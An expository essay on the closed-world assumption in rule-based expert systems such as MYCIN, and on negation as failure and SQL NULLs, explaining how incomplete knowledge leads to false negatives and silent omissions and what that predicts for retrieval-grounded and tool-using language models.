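# Closed-world reasoning in expert systems, and what it predicts for retrieval-grounded and tool-using models

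## Expert systems and the closed-world assumption

An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit facts and rules and applies them to a problem that a user describes. Development began in the mid-1960s with DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, and by the 1980s researchers had built expert systems for many parts of medicine and engineering. These programs seldom made anything up, because every conclusion had to come from something a person had entered. But when information was missing, many of them treated it as false or left it out of the answer without a warning. Logicians call the first practice the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is neither stored nor derivable is false.

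Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and a general inference engine, which applies them to reach answers. MYCIN advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, and most of its knowledge was written as if-then rules. One rule, given in plain English in van Melle's chapter *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test, rod-shaped, and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

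Rules can be linked into chains. Given "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", an engine that starts from the fact A can work forwards to C. MYCIN mostly worked backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal, and checked their conditions. If a condition was still unknown, the engine looked for other rules that might settle it, and if those failed, it prompted the doctor for the answer. It stored the doctor's replies as facts about the current patient, separate from the medical knowledge supplied by experts, which stayed the same for every patient.

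Fabrication was rare under this arrangement because the program could not name an organism missing from its vocabulary or cite a rule that did not exist. It could still be wrong if an expert wrote a bad rule or a doctor mistyped a result.

### Two kinds of gap

Either store can have holes in it, and the two sorts of hole behave very differently.

The first is a missing fact about the case. For example, the doctor cannot say whether the organism is anaerobic because the laboratory has not yet established it. Van Melle explains that MYCIN then ignored the rule that needed the fact and went on to others. The doctor at least knew that a question had gone unanswered. The program could also distinguish "no" from "unknown", because it gave each fact about the patient a number between −1 and 1, where −1 meant certainty that the statement was false.

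The second is a fact or rule missing from the knowledge base, such as the rule that would recognise this infection or the drug that would treat it. The engine generates questions only from the conditions of existing rules, so it cannot ask about what is missing. The consultation finishes normally, with no unanswered question to alert the user to the gap.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, tried to detect gaps of this second kind automatically. They count a rule as missing when a situation calls for an inference but no rule succeeds in that situation and produces the conclusion. They tested their checker on ONCOCIN, a system that advised a Stanford cancer clinic on chemotherapy. The checker collected all the rules that set a particular value, such as the dose of one drug, and listed the conditions those rules used. It then tabulated every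 combination of the conditions' values and flagged the combinations that had no rule. In one example, three conditions with two possible values each gave eight combinations, two of which had no rule. Running the checker periodically revealed several rules that the oncology expert had overlooked.

The columns of the table come from conditions that existing rules already mention. If the experts never thought of some factor, it gets no column, and the table looks complete without it. A program can search for gaps only within the framework its builders gave it.

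### Lunar rocks and volcanoes

The question of what a program should answer when it finds nothing came up early in work on SCHOLAR, a program at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman that tutored students in geography through dialogue. Carbonell and Collins (1974) distinguished closed worlds, in which a system has the complete set of objects and their properties, from open worlds, in which it does not. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) extended the distinction and repeated its two best examples.

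If a catalogue of the rocks that astronauts brought back from the Moon lists no basaltic rocks, "no" is a sensible answer to whether they brought any back. But a geography database might happen to list no volcanoes in the United States. Answering "no" to whether the country has any would then be false, and Collins and colleagues suggest "I don't know" as the more appropriate reply. They warn that in an open world, anyone who says "no" merely because a search found nothing will often be wrong.

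Whether a program's records are complete affects more than yes-or-no questions. A program can find the smallest block in a scene if it has a record of every block. It can't reliably find the shortest river in the United States if it has records of only some rivers, because the shortest one in its database may not be the shortest in the country. Counting also requires complete records. A program can count the nonstop flights from Boston to Chicago by going through a full list of flights, but it can't find out how many Americans are over thirty by counting the people in a small database.

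Whether a world is closed or open depends on whether the list is exhaustive, as Carbonell and Collins point out, not on its size. For most people, the American states are a closed set and cattle breeds are an open one. An open world can also contain closed sets. A system with incomplete knowledge of geography may still hold all fifty states, and can then count how many of them lie on the Pacific.

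Collins and colleagues add that where this line falls depends on what the person answering knows, not on the outside world. Most adult Americans, for example, can say with confidence that Moldavia is not a US state, and some know South America well enough to say that it isn't there either. Far fewer know all the countries of the world, so the same people may have to answer "I don't know" when asked whether Moldavia is a country.

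### Reiter's bargain

The name "closed-world assumption" comes from the logician Raymond Reiter, whose *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) compares two ways of answering a query. Anything neither stored nor derivable is treated as unknown under the open-world assumption and as false under the closed-world assumption. In Reiter's example, an airline's database lists all its flights and the cities they connect, so someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 will conclude that the flight does not connect them.

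The reason for adopting the closed-world rule was practical. Reiter imagines a database of four teachers and three students, with four entries recording who teaches whom. Two of the teachers teach student B, so the obvious answer to a query for teachers who do not teach B is the other two. Ordinary logic returns nobody, because a missing entry does not prove that a teacher does not teach B. To get the obvious answer without the rule, someone would have to enter the eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones.

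The imbalance gets much worse as a database grows. If an airline has 500 flights and serves 100 cities, and each flight goes from one city to one other, there are 500 true statements about which flight goes where and more than 4.9 million false ones. Entering all the false ones by hand would be impractical. The closed-world rule lets the system infer that they are false, so the database needs to store only the true ones.

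The method, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the person who built the teaching database had been unsure whether some teacher taught some student, the method would have been invalid, because a blank could have meant either that the teacher did not teach the student or that the answer was unknown. Reiter thought that most applications could meet this requirement. Carbonell and Collins had come to nearly the opposite view, that most human knowledge is open-ended and that procedures suited to a closed world do not carry over.

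The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Carbonell and Collins had themselves listed an airline reservations system among the closed worlds. An airline decides which flights it operates, so its list can hardly differ from the facts, and the same is true of a properly kept payroll or stock ledger. But making a list doesn't determine where volcanoes are or which bacteria can infect a patient. Reiter's confidence therefore suits an institution's records of its own acts much better than it suits medical knowledge, which many of the famous expert systems relied on.

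### Four ways to answer

Suppose a geography database lists only one American volcano, Kīlauea in Hawaii, although Alaska, Washington, Oregon and California also have volcanoes. A user asks which US states have volcanoes. The reply can go wrong in three ways, or it can acknowledge that the database is incomplete.

| Kind of answer | Definition | Reply to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Stating a fact, source or entity that has no basis in the evidence or the world | "Hawaii and Florida." |
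| False negative | Answering "no" or "none" about something that is true or exists | "Hawaii. No other state has any." |
| Silent omission | Leaving out something true and relevant without saying that the answer may be incomplete | "Hawaii." |
| Abstention | Saying openly that the answer is unknown or that the evidence is insufficient | "Hawaii has. The database may be incomplete, so the other states remain unknown." |

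The second and third replies can leave a reader with the same false belief. "Hawaii" is true and matches the database, but a reader who asked *which* states have volcanoes will probably take it to mean that only Hawaii does. Unlike the false negative, the silent omission contains no false sentence to point to afterwards. The partial abstention in the table gives the part of the answer that the evidence supports and marks the rest as open.

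Abstention is not always the safe choice, though. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of a request to deploy software that has passed its tests but has no entry on whether anyone approved its release. If the record of approvals is incomplete, the approval is unknown and somebody should ask. If the record is complete, the missing entry means that nobody approved the release, and the system should refuse the request. The visible facts are the same in both cases, but a system that answers "unknown" to both is wrong about one of them, as is a system that always answers "no".

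The example also shows why a rule for the whole database is often too broad. Approvals may be complete while other parts of the same record are incomplete. The local closed-world assumption therefore applies the closed-world rule only to the parts of a source that someone has declared complete.

### From rules to retrieved documents

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a huge body of it. When it answers from its training alone, it may state things that have no basis. One common remedy is to give it evidence. A retrieval-grounded model receives documents that a search system has fetched for the question, with an instruction to answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A tool-using model makes its own requests, such as web searches or database queries, and works from the results. In both cases the model relies on a limited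 body of evidence about the world, much as an expert system relied on its knowledge base.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) poses a version of the volcano problem. A model sees a list of paper titles and is asked whether any paper at a certain conference, across all its tracks, has the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. No title on the list contains the phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top twenty results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track alone, the answer is "unknown". The main-track index is complete for its own subject, but it doesn't cover the other tracks that the question includes.

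The claim at issue is that expert systems and retrieval-grounded or tool-using models share a tradeoff. Restricting a system's answers to a fixed body of evidence reduces fabrication but increases silent omissions and false negatives wherever that evidence is incomplete. An obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that an expert system had no other source when its knowledge base ran out, whereas a language model can still use what it learned in training. It may fill the gap correctly or invent an answer.

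The comparison also needs some care on the expert-system side, because many expert systems closed their world by means other than Reiter's logic.

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book on MYCIN, Buchanan and Shortliffe include a "closed world" among the features of problems that suit a system of its type. They mean a bounded vocabulary that still covers what users need to describe. This differs from Reiter's rule, which treats an unlisted flight as nonexistent. A program with a bounded vocabulary has no word for an unlisted disease, so it can't treat the disease as either true or false and can only choose from its fixed list.

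Default rules could also hide gaps in an expert system's knowledge. Suwa and colleagues describe how some of ONCOCIN's rules supplied a usual value when no other rule had succeeded. This is sensible when the experts have already covered the unusual cases. If they forgot one, and the default's own conditions hold, the program returns the usual dose for a patient who is an exception. Because the program outputs a dose and not a negative conclusion, users don't see a "no" that they might question.

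Builders could also make a rule fire *because* a fact was absent. The rule language CLIPS has a special condition for this, and its manual gives the reason in the section *Not Conditional Element*: "Sometimes the lack of information is meaningful". But a missing fact is not always meaningful. For example, a rule might recommend penicillin if the record contains no penicillin allergy. This works well for a patient whose allergies a nurse has checked. The rule also recommends penicillin for a patient whom nobody has asked, because the record looks exactly the same.

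## How a missing fact becomes the answer no

Reiter's definition of the closed-world assumption works like a recipe. Its raw material is the ground atom, a simple statement that applies one relation to named things, such as "teacher a teaches student B". Write down every ground atom that the database's vocabulary allows. Wherever the stored facts and rules fail to prove one, add its negation. Then answer the question by ordinary logic from the enlarged set. In symbols, for a database DB, the closed-world answers are whatever follows from

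DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom that DB does not prove}

where ∪ joins two sets and ¬ means "not".

Reiter's teaching database has four teachers (a to d), three students (A to C) and four entries: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The open-world answer to "Who does not teach B?" is nobody, because the entries prove no negative statement. In closed-world reasoning, the other eight of the twelve possible teacher-student pairings are assumed false. These include "c teaches B" and "d teaches B", so the closed-world answer is c and d.

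Suppose that d does teach B but a clerk forgot to enter it. The calculation still returns c and d as teachers who don't teach B, and no step reveals the mistake. A fifth teacher whom nobody had entered would appear neither among those who teach B nor among those who don't, because the recipe negates only atoms built from names already in the database.

If the database also has rules, an atom counts as false only when it is neither stored nor derivable from the rules. In Reiter's inventory example, the supplier Foobar has no entries in the table of who supplies what, but a rule states that Foobar supplies all widgets. The engine therefore derives a supply fact for each of the four widgets and treats as false only the claims that Foobar supplies the three other parts.

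Reiter also proved that, as long as the enlarged set is consistent, closing the world makes no difference to a plain positive question. "Who teaches B?" gets the answer a and b under both assumptions. To answer "Who doesn't teach B?", the engine can subtract B's teachers from the list of all teachers, without writing out the eight negations. So if d teaches B but that fact is missing, the positive answer is incomplete, while the negative answer wrongly includes d among those who don't teach B.

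### A database that contains an "or"

The recipe breaks down when a database records that one of two things is true without recording which. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, describe a database whose only entry is that supplier S2 or supplier S3 supplies part P1. The entry doesn't prove that S2 supplies the part or that S3 does, so the recipe adds that S2 doesn't and that S3 doesn't. These additions together contradict the entry, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The open-world assumption can handle the entry because it allows what Reiter calls an indefinite answer, "S2 or S3".

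Reiter proved that a large class of databases can't get into this state. If a database is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive conclusion, closing it leaves it consistent. "If A and B, then C" is a Horn clause, and so is plain "C", but "if A, then B or C" is not.

To see why, imagine a world in which everything derivable from the database is true and everything else is false. Every if-then rule holds in this world, because if a rule's conditions are all derivable, so is its conclusion. A clause that only rules out some combination of facts also holds, since otherwise the database would have been inconsistent before the negations were added. The added negations hold because they cover only what is not derivable. All these statements are true in the same world, so they are consistent. The argument fails for "S2 or S3 supplies P1". Neither half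 is derivable, so both are false in this world, which makes the entry false.

If-then rules with a single conclusion fit the restriction well, but it's a poor fit for uncertain knowledge, such as when a doctor knows that a patient has one of two infections but has no test yet to tell which.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a database's answers are true. The teaching database with the forgotten entry is a Horn database, and closing it produces no contradiction, only a false statement about d. A consistency checker can detect the contradiction caused by an "or", but not a forgotten entry.

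### Negation as failure

Working programs infer negations one at a time, as they need them. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes a query evaluator that tests "not P" by trying to prove P, both from the stored facts and by working backwards through the rules, as MYCIN did. If every possible proof of P fails, the evaluator infers "not P" and continues as though it had found "not P" in the database. If any proof succeeds, "not P" fails.

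Clark's rule and Reiter's assumption can differ when a search never ends. Given only the rule "p if p", an engine trying to prove p must first prove p, so it loops forever. Reiter's assumption makes p false because nothing proves it, but Clark's rule draws no conclusion because the search never ends in failure. Apt and Bol (1994) explain in *Logic Programming and Negation* that Clark's weaker rule has an advantage because a program can easily recognise a search that has stopped without success, while no general method can determine whether an atom is unprovable.

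Clark justified the rule by treating a database as shorthand for a fuller one, the completed database, which turns "if" into "if and only if". Suppose a program has two rules about drugs:

- Two drugs interact if one slows the breakdown of the other.
- Two drugs interact if both thin the blood.

In the completed version, two drugs interact *if and only if* one slows the breakdown of the other or both thin the blood. A statement with no entry and no rule becomes equivalent to "false", as the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains. Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the completed database. The rule is therefore sound relative to that database, not the one people wrote. The "only if" half is correct if the two rules cover every way drugs can interact, but the completion adds it even when they don't.

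Sometimes the author of the rules does mean "only if". In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues turned the 1981 statute on British citizenship into a program whose negation treated the unknown as false. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, they defended this by arguing that legislation often specifies all the cases in which a term applies, so it is safe there to conclude "no" when the program can't prove that it does. That defence covers the statute's definitions but not the facts of an applicant's life, such as a parent's birthplace that nobody has entered, because no statute makes the record of those facts complete.

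A conclusion that rests on a failed search must be withdrawn if a new fact makes the search succeed. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but negation as failure is not. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* illustrates this with a program that helps to choose holidays. One rule states that a resort is away from the beach unless the program can prove that it is on one. With no information about a resort, the program therefore concludes that it is away from the beach. When someone adds that the resort is on the beach, the program drops that conclusion and infers that guests can swim there. If the fact that the resort lies on an enclosed bay near a big city is added, the program withdraws the conclusion about swimming. It restores that conclusion when someone adds that the city is in British Columbia, which the rules treat as an exception.

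Apt and Bol separate two uses of such reasoning. A timetable contains complete information, and leaving out the absent connections merely saves space. In other cases, the program draws a conclusion from incomplete information. Given that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws that conclusion when the fact that Tweety is a penguin is added. Reiter later proposed a separate system, default logic, for conclusions of this kind. A new timetable entry normally means that the service has changed, whereas the added fact about Tweety means that the earlier answer was wrong. Before the new information arrives, though, both answers come from the same mechanism and look equally certain.

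### A thousand drug pairs

An invented example shows how often the answers would be wrong. Of 1,000 pairs of drugs, 50 interact dangerously. A table lists 40 of the 50 and contains no false entries, so its recall, the share of true items it contains, is 80%. Someone asks about every pair in turn.

| Pairs | Closed system | Open system |
|---|---|---|
| 40 listed interactions | "Yes" (right) | "Yes" (right) |
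| 10 unlisted interactions | "No" (wrong) | "Unknown" |
| 950 pairs that do not interact | "No" (right) | "Unknown" |

The closed system answers "no" 960 times and is wrong 10 of those times, so 990 of its 1,000 answers, or 99%, are right. But it denies 10 of the 50 interactions, or 20%, and the table was built to identify interactions. The 99% is also less impressive given that a closed system with an empty table would answer "no" to everything and still be right 95% of the time.

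The open system makes no false statements, but it also never answers "no". It therefore answers "unknown" for 950 harmless pairs as well as 10 dangerous ones, and a pharmacist who had to investigate every "unknown" would have 960 pairs to check.

How far to trust a particular "no" depends on the pair. Let p be the prior, the chance that the pair interacts before anyone consults the table, and let r be the table's recall. The table lists the pair with probability pr, so the chance that it does not is 1 − pr. The chance that the pair interacts and is nevertheless unlisted is p(1 − r). Dividing the second of these by the first gives the chance that an unlisted pair interacts:

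p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

For a pair picked at random from the thousand, p is 0.05 and r is 0.8. The formula gives 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, which matches the 10 wrong answers among 960. If p is 0.5 and the table is the same, the formula gives 0.1/0.6, so about 17% of "no" answers are false.

| Chance of interaction before looking | If the table lists 50% of interactions | If it lists 80% | If it lists 95% |
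|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 44.4% | 16.7% |

Finding no entry is some evidence against an interaction if the table lists at least some of the real ones. It multiplies the odds of an interaction by 1 − r, where r is the table's recall. At 80% recall the odds fall to a fifth of what they were, which is more than enough to answer no if they started at 1 to 19, but not nearly enough if they started even.

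The higher rows of the table matter because people rarely ask about random pairs. A pharmacist looks up two drugs because a patient who takes both has fainted, because the drugs act on the same organ, or because a colleague half remembers a warning. Each reason raises p above 5%. For software that screens every prescription in a hospital, p is closer to the average. A closed system can therefore do very well on a random sample and much worse on the questions worried people ask.

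Suchenek and Sunderraman argue that a database should store the rarer kind of statement and treat the common kind as the default. If few orders are late, it should list the late ones. If about 80% are late, it should list the on-time orders and assume the rest are late. They mainly want to keep the database compact. Their advice also keeps p low for a randomly chosen item, but it can't do so for the items that users choose to ask about.

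The formula uses the same recall for every pair, which may understate the table's coverage of the most suspicious pairs. If researchers studied those pairs first, the table might list 95% of the interactions among them, and the risk at p = 0.5 would fall to about 5%. For a new drug, recall could instead be lower than the formula assumes, because many interactions are suspected but few studies have been completed. Recall also falls as new drugs arrive unless someone keeps the table up to date.

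### Rules that act on the gap

So far a missing entry has produced a wrong "no", which a sceptical user could at least question. Inside a longer chain of rules, that "no" may never reach the user. Suppose the program has this rule:

*Prescribe drug X if X treats the patient's condition and the table lists no interaction between X and anything else the patient takes.*

The patient already takes drug Y, and X and Y are one of the ten unlisted pairs. The engine confirms that X treats the condition. It then tries to prove that X and Y interact, finds no entry, and counts the second condition as met. It outputs "Prescribe X". If the doctor asks for the reasoning, the program can show a complete chain in which every condition succeeded.

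As with the penicillin rule in the previous section, a gap in the records has become a confident positive recommendation. The risk grows with the number of checks. If a patient takes five other drugs, and each unlisted pair independently has a 1% chance of interacting, the recommendation has about a 5% chance of overlooking at least one interaction.

If no rule has a negated condition, a missing fact can only remove conclusions. A rule that needs the fact doesn't fire, and the system loses whatever depended on that rule. When a condition contains a "not", a missing fact can add a conclusion, and a second "not" can make that added conclusion block another one. Suppose one rule recommends a drug unless an interaction is listed, and another sends the case to a pharmacist unless the program has recommended a drug. If a real interaction isn't listed, the program makes a bad recommendation and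 also skips the review that might have caught it.

An open system avoids this by requiring proof that X and Y do not interact. A table of interactions contains no such proof for any pair, so the rule would never fire for a patient who takes another drug. The program would be safe but of little use to most of the people who need it.

Closing the world still prevents invented entities, because every statement the recipe adds uses names and relations already in the database. These statements are all denials, and they are supported only by the assumption that the table is complete, not by evidence about the particular pair. If the table is incomplete, the output may contain false denials and recommendations based on them.

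### Missing values in SQL

Database researchers have measured errors of this kind in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, which marks a missing value with the word NULL. Nutt and Razniewski's *Completeness of Queries over SQL Databases* describes two ways a database can be incomplete. Whole records may be missing, as in the drug table, or a record may contain a NULL. The measurements concern NULLs, which should be the easier case because the database at least marks where a value is missing.

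Guagliardo and Libkin, in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls*, describe a bookshop with three orders, Ord1, Ord2 and Ord3, and two customers, John and Mary. The payments table shows that John paid for Ord1 and Mary for Ord2. One query correctly returns Ord3 as the only unpaid order, and another correctly finds no customers without an order. When they replace just the order number in Mary's payment with NULL, the first query returns no unpaid orders and the second lists Mary as a customer without an order.

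SQL's third truth value, "unknown", does not prevent this. Comparing anything with a NULL gives unknown rather than true or false, but when SQL selects rows, it keeps only those whose condition is true, so unknown has the same effect as false. In Mary's case, an inner query searches for an order that matches her payment. Each comparison with the NULL comes out unknown, so the inner query returns no rows. The outer condition, NOT EXISTS, is true whenever the inner result is empty, whether the comparisons were unknown or false, so Mary goes on the list.

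The empty list of unpaid orders misleads in a different way. The NULL could stand for either Ord2 or Ord3, so SQL returns neither. But there are three orders and only two payments, each for a single order, so at least one order is unpaid. A reader who takes the empty list to mean that everyone has paid is wrong. The database implies "Ord2 or Ord3", the kind of indefinite answer that Reiter's open-world queries allow. Guagliardo and Libkin don't count this as a missed answer, because no particular order is certain to be unpaid.

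The result can also depend on how a programmer words the query. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives three SQL queries that most people would expect to list what is in table R but not in table S. R contains the number 1 and a NULL, and S contains only a NULL. One query returns nothing, another returns all of R, and the third returns just the 1.

Guagliardo and Libkin then tested larger databases with TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates a business with customers, orders and suppliers. Few of its queries use NOT EXISTS, so they added typical textbook queries adapted to the same data. In the columns that permit NULLs, they randomly replaced between 0.5% and 10% of values with them. They generated 100 databases for each rate and ran each query five times with different random settings. They counted an answer as a false positive if it was not certain, meaning that some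 way of filling in the NULLs would make it wrong.

Every SQL query tested produced false positives, even with only 0.5% of values missing, and in extreme cases almost all the answers were false positives. A false positive here is an uncertain answer, meaning one that the data do not support. It may still happen to be true, so the results do not measure how often SQL's answers are false. The counts are lower bounds, because finding every uncertain answer is computationally hard. The missing values were also scattered at random, and real gaps are unlikely to be.

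Negation causes SQL's wrong answers when facts are missing. For queries without negation in any form, SQL provably returns only certain answers. Such queries are the majority, at least in benchmarks. *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012) reports explicit negation in 4 of the 22 queries in the business benchmark TPC-H, 8 of 99 in TPC-DS, another business benchmark, and 2 of 48 in SkyServer. These figures leave out operations that involve negation only implicitly. A user could run dozens of queries without trouble and then get a wrong list from the first one that searches for what is absent.

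For *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022) surveyed 175 people, about three quarters of them practitioners and the rest academics. More than 80% of those who answered a question about how often they encountered NULLs said often or regularly. Most accepted SQL's behaviour on simple queries, but many were dissatisfied with its answers to queries that involved negation or totals. As a remedy, some wanted longer answers, some wanted shorter and safer ones, and others wanted only a warning. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and online forums, and only 94 people finished the survey, so the percentages may not hold for database users in general.

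Guagliardo and Libkin prefer the shorter, safer answers because they consider false positives the worse error, "an outright lie as opposed to hiding some of the truth". Their method rewrites a query so that it returns only certain answers. To list what is in one table and not in another, the rewritten query drops any item that *could* match something in the second table once someone fills in the blanks. This removes Mary from the list of customers without an order. The method can also leave out answers that are certain, though in the tests where the researchers checked, it missed none that the ordinary queries had found. Half the rewritten queries took less than 4% longer to run. Some ran over a thousand times faster, while others took two to four times as long. A companion rewriting avoids missing answers but may include false ones.

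Both rewritings rely on the NULL to show where a value is missing. Aref and colleagues would remove NULLs from the query language, partly because the same marker can mean "unknown", "not applicable" or "bad data". They would split a table into smaller ones that contain only known values. In the bookshop, the table linking payments to orders would then have one row, for John's payment. A query for orders that don't appear in it would return Ord2 and Ord3, although Mary has paid for Ord2. By comparing the smaller tables, a careful programmer could still discover that Mary's payment has no order attached. A similar check wouldn't reveal a missing interaction in the drug table, because an unlisted interaction leaves no trace there.

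## What diagnostic programs did outside their lists

A closed drug table returns "no" for any pair it doesn't list. Diagnostic programs usually asked questions, weighed the replies and named a few likely causes instead, but they never mentioned a disease their builders had left out. MYCIN is well documented because its builders described its workings in detail, published its sessions and wrote frankly about its defects.

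### From question to prescription

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* divides a MYCIN consultation into four stages. The program determined which organisms, if any, were causing significant disease, worked out their likely identity, listed the drugs that might help, and chose the best of them. A single "goal rule" started this process, and its first condition was that some organism required therapy. To check that, the program had to determine whether the organism was significant, and one rule for this checked whether the specimen came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a specimen came from, so the program asked the doctor.

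MYCIN attached a number between −1 and 1, called a certainty factor, to each fact. Shortliffe gives the example of an organism that is certainly gram-negative (1.0), probably rod-shaped (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). A rule with a strength of 0.8 assigns organisms with all three features to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. MYCIN multiplied the lowest of the three values, 0.6, by the rule's strength, which gave the conclusion a certainty factor of 0.48. If a second rule supported the same conclusion, the program combined the two values x and y as x + y(1 − x), so that support could build up without passing 1.

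MYCIN treated a value as unknown if its certainty was 0.2 or less, and it stopped checking a rule as soon as one condition fell that low. Two rules that each gave 0.1 for *Streptococcus* would together give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so MYCIN would drop *Streptococcus* from consideration. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, Buchanan and Shortliffe call the cutoff arbitrary and say it was meant to shorten the consultation, which still usually ran to 50 or 60 questions. The cutoff also kept MYCIN from treating for everything, since a sick patient shows a little evidence for almost any disease.

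The program could leave out a disease even when it had the disease's name and some evidence for it. MYCIN partly made up for this when choosing therapy, because it tried to cover both the likely organisms and the less likely ones that would be dangerous to miss. Buchanan and Shortliffe came to think that the certainty factors had never been pure measures of belief, because the experts who supplied them had mixed in the risk of failing to treat.

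### Two ways to say "not"

MYCIN had several ways to write a negative condition, and no general rule that made every missing fact false. Shortliffe defines one, THOUGHTNOT, as true only when the certainty is below −0.2, so it requires evidence against the statement. Another, NOTSAME, is true whenever the certainty is 0.2 or less, which includes zero, where the program has no evidence either way. NOTSAME is therefore negation as failure with a cutoff. If nothing in the record bears on whether an organism is *Streptococcus*, the condition "not *Streptococcus*" fails with THOUGHTNOT and succeeds with NOTSAME. Whoever wrote a rule therefore chose, for each negative condition, whether to close the world, and the English version that a doctor could read might not make the choice obvious.

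The builders rarely discussed the matter in these terms. The index of their book lists the closed-world assumption on two pages, and neither passage is about Reiter's rule. One is the remark about bounded vocabularies in the list of suitable problems. The other, in Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring*, concerns GUIDON, a program that taught medical students by taking them through cases MYCIN had solved. Clancey, who borrows the phrase from Carbonell and Collins, calls the world of a lesson closed because MYCIN's consultation has already determined which objects, attributes and values matter to the case.

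A footnote addresses the possibility that a student might bring a case beyond the program's expertise. MYCIN covered only bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) and meningitis, and it could detect simple cases outside that range, such as those with signs of another infection. Clancey didn't rely on this ability and restricted the lessons to a library of just over 100 cases that physicians had approved. That restriction is a good way to close the world for teaching, but a hospital can't limit its admissions to approved cases.

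### What happened after "unknown"

MYCIN skipped every rule that needed an unknown fact, which could have left it without a conclusion, so its builders wrote overlapping rules that could reach the same conclusion from different facts. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a meningitis case in which purpura, a purple rash, was an important clue to meningococcal infection. If the doctor had missed the rash, MYCIN would still have recommended treatment for that infection because of the patient's age and spinal fluid.

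Overlapping rules can compensate for a missing fact about the patient, but not for a consideration that appears in no rule. A consultation from April 1981 shows the difference. Shortliffe (1981), in *what MYCIN says*, sent a colleague the transcript of a session about a four-month-old baby with suspected meningitis. The program asked 42 questions and continued despite two "unknown" answers, one about a chest X-ray and one about exposure to contagious disease. It concluded that the cause was probably viral, recommended no antibiotics, and advised repeating the lumbar puncture within 8 to 24 hours.

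The baby's doctors at Stanford had already started two antibiotics. Shortliffe explains in his covering note that they did so as much because a urinary tract infection was likely as because of the spinal fluid, which was only mildly abnormal, and that "MYCIN knows nothing about infections at other sites". The transcript is not quite a clean test, because the program asked whether the doctor suspected an infection at a site from which no specimen had come, and the answer typed in was "no". But the program's advice included no warning that it had not considered infections elsewhere. Shortliffe added the warning by hand because he feared the session would otherwise raise more questions than it answered.

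The program could give such a warning if someone asked the right question, but a doctor who followed the consultation to its end had no reason to ask it. In a session from the late 1970s, a user asked how the program would treat pneumococcal pneumonia. It replied that it could treat only three kinds of infection and that, because its knowledge base was incomplete, it would handle all others like bacteraemia.

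Even among the 120 organisms on MYCIN's list, the rules linked only 25 directly to evidence, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. The program considered the others based on tables or the results of earlier cultures.

In a session from November 1977, MYCIN misdiagnosed a stored case because it lacked one rule. The patient was a 73-year-old woman with cryptococcal meningitis, which is caused by a fungus. Her record included an India ink stain of her spinal fluid that showed yeast-like cells, but no rule linked that stain to the fungus. MYCIN named a virus as the probable cause and recommended supportive care. It reported that it had been unable to identify the organism on the slide only after the expert at the keyboard replied that its answer was wrong. The expert typed in a rule connecting the stain with *Cryptococcus* at a strength of 0.7, and within minutes MYCIN recommended two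 antifungal drugs for the same case.

The repair was quick because the expert already knew the answer. To a doctor who didn't, "virus" would have looked like any other diagnosis.

### Cholera and Legionnaires' disease

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who had argued since 1958 that programs would need common sense, used MYCIN as the main example in a lecture on expert systems. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) calls such programs brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned for and usually don't recognise their own limits.

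McCarthy begins with the kinds of things MYCIN could have information about. These included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were only partly represented. The program asked many questions about the current patient but could not compare two patients' infections, so McCarthy thought it would be hard to make it learn from experience.

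If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy accepts that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria. But cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Shortliffe had recognized the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that a description of the patient would be complete only if the program's parameters included everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

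The other example is the bacterium *Legionella*, which causes Legionnaires' disease. Researchers came to understand it only after MYCIN was finished, and when a user typed in its name, the program returned "unrecognized response". According to Shortliffe's description of the question routine, MYCIN compared each answer with a set of expected values, looked for a synonym in its dictionary, and tried to correct the spelling. If all three failed, it displayed a message that the answer was not recognised, listed some acceptable ones and asked again.

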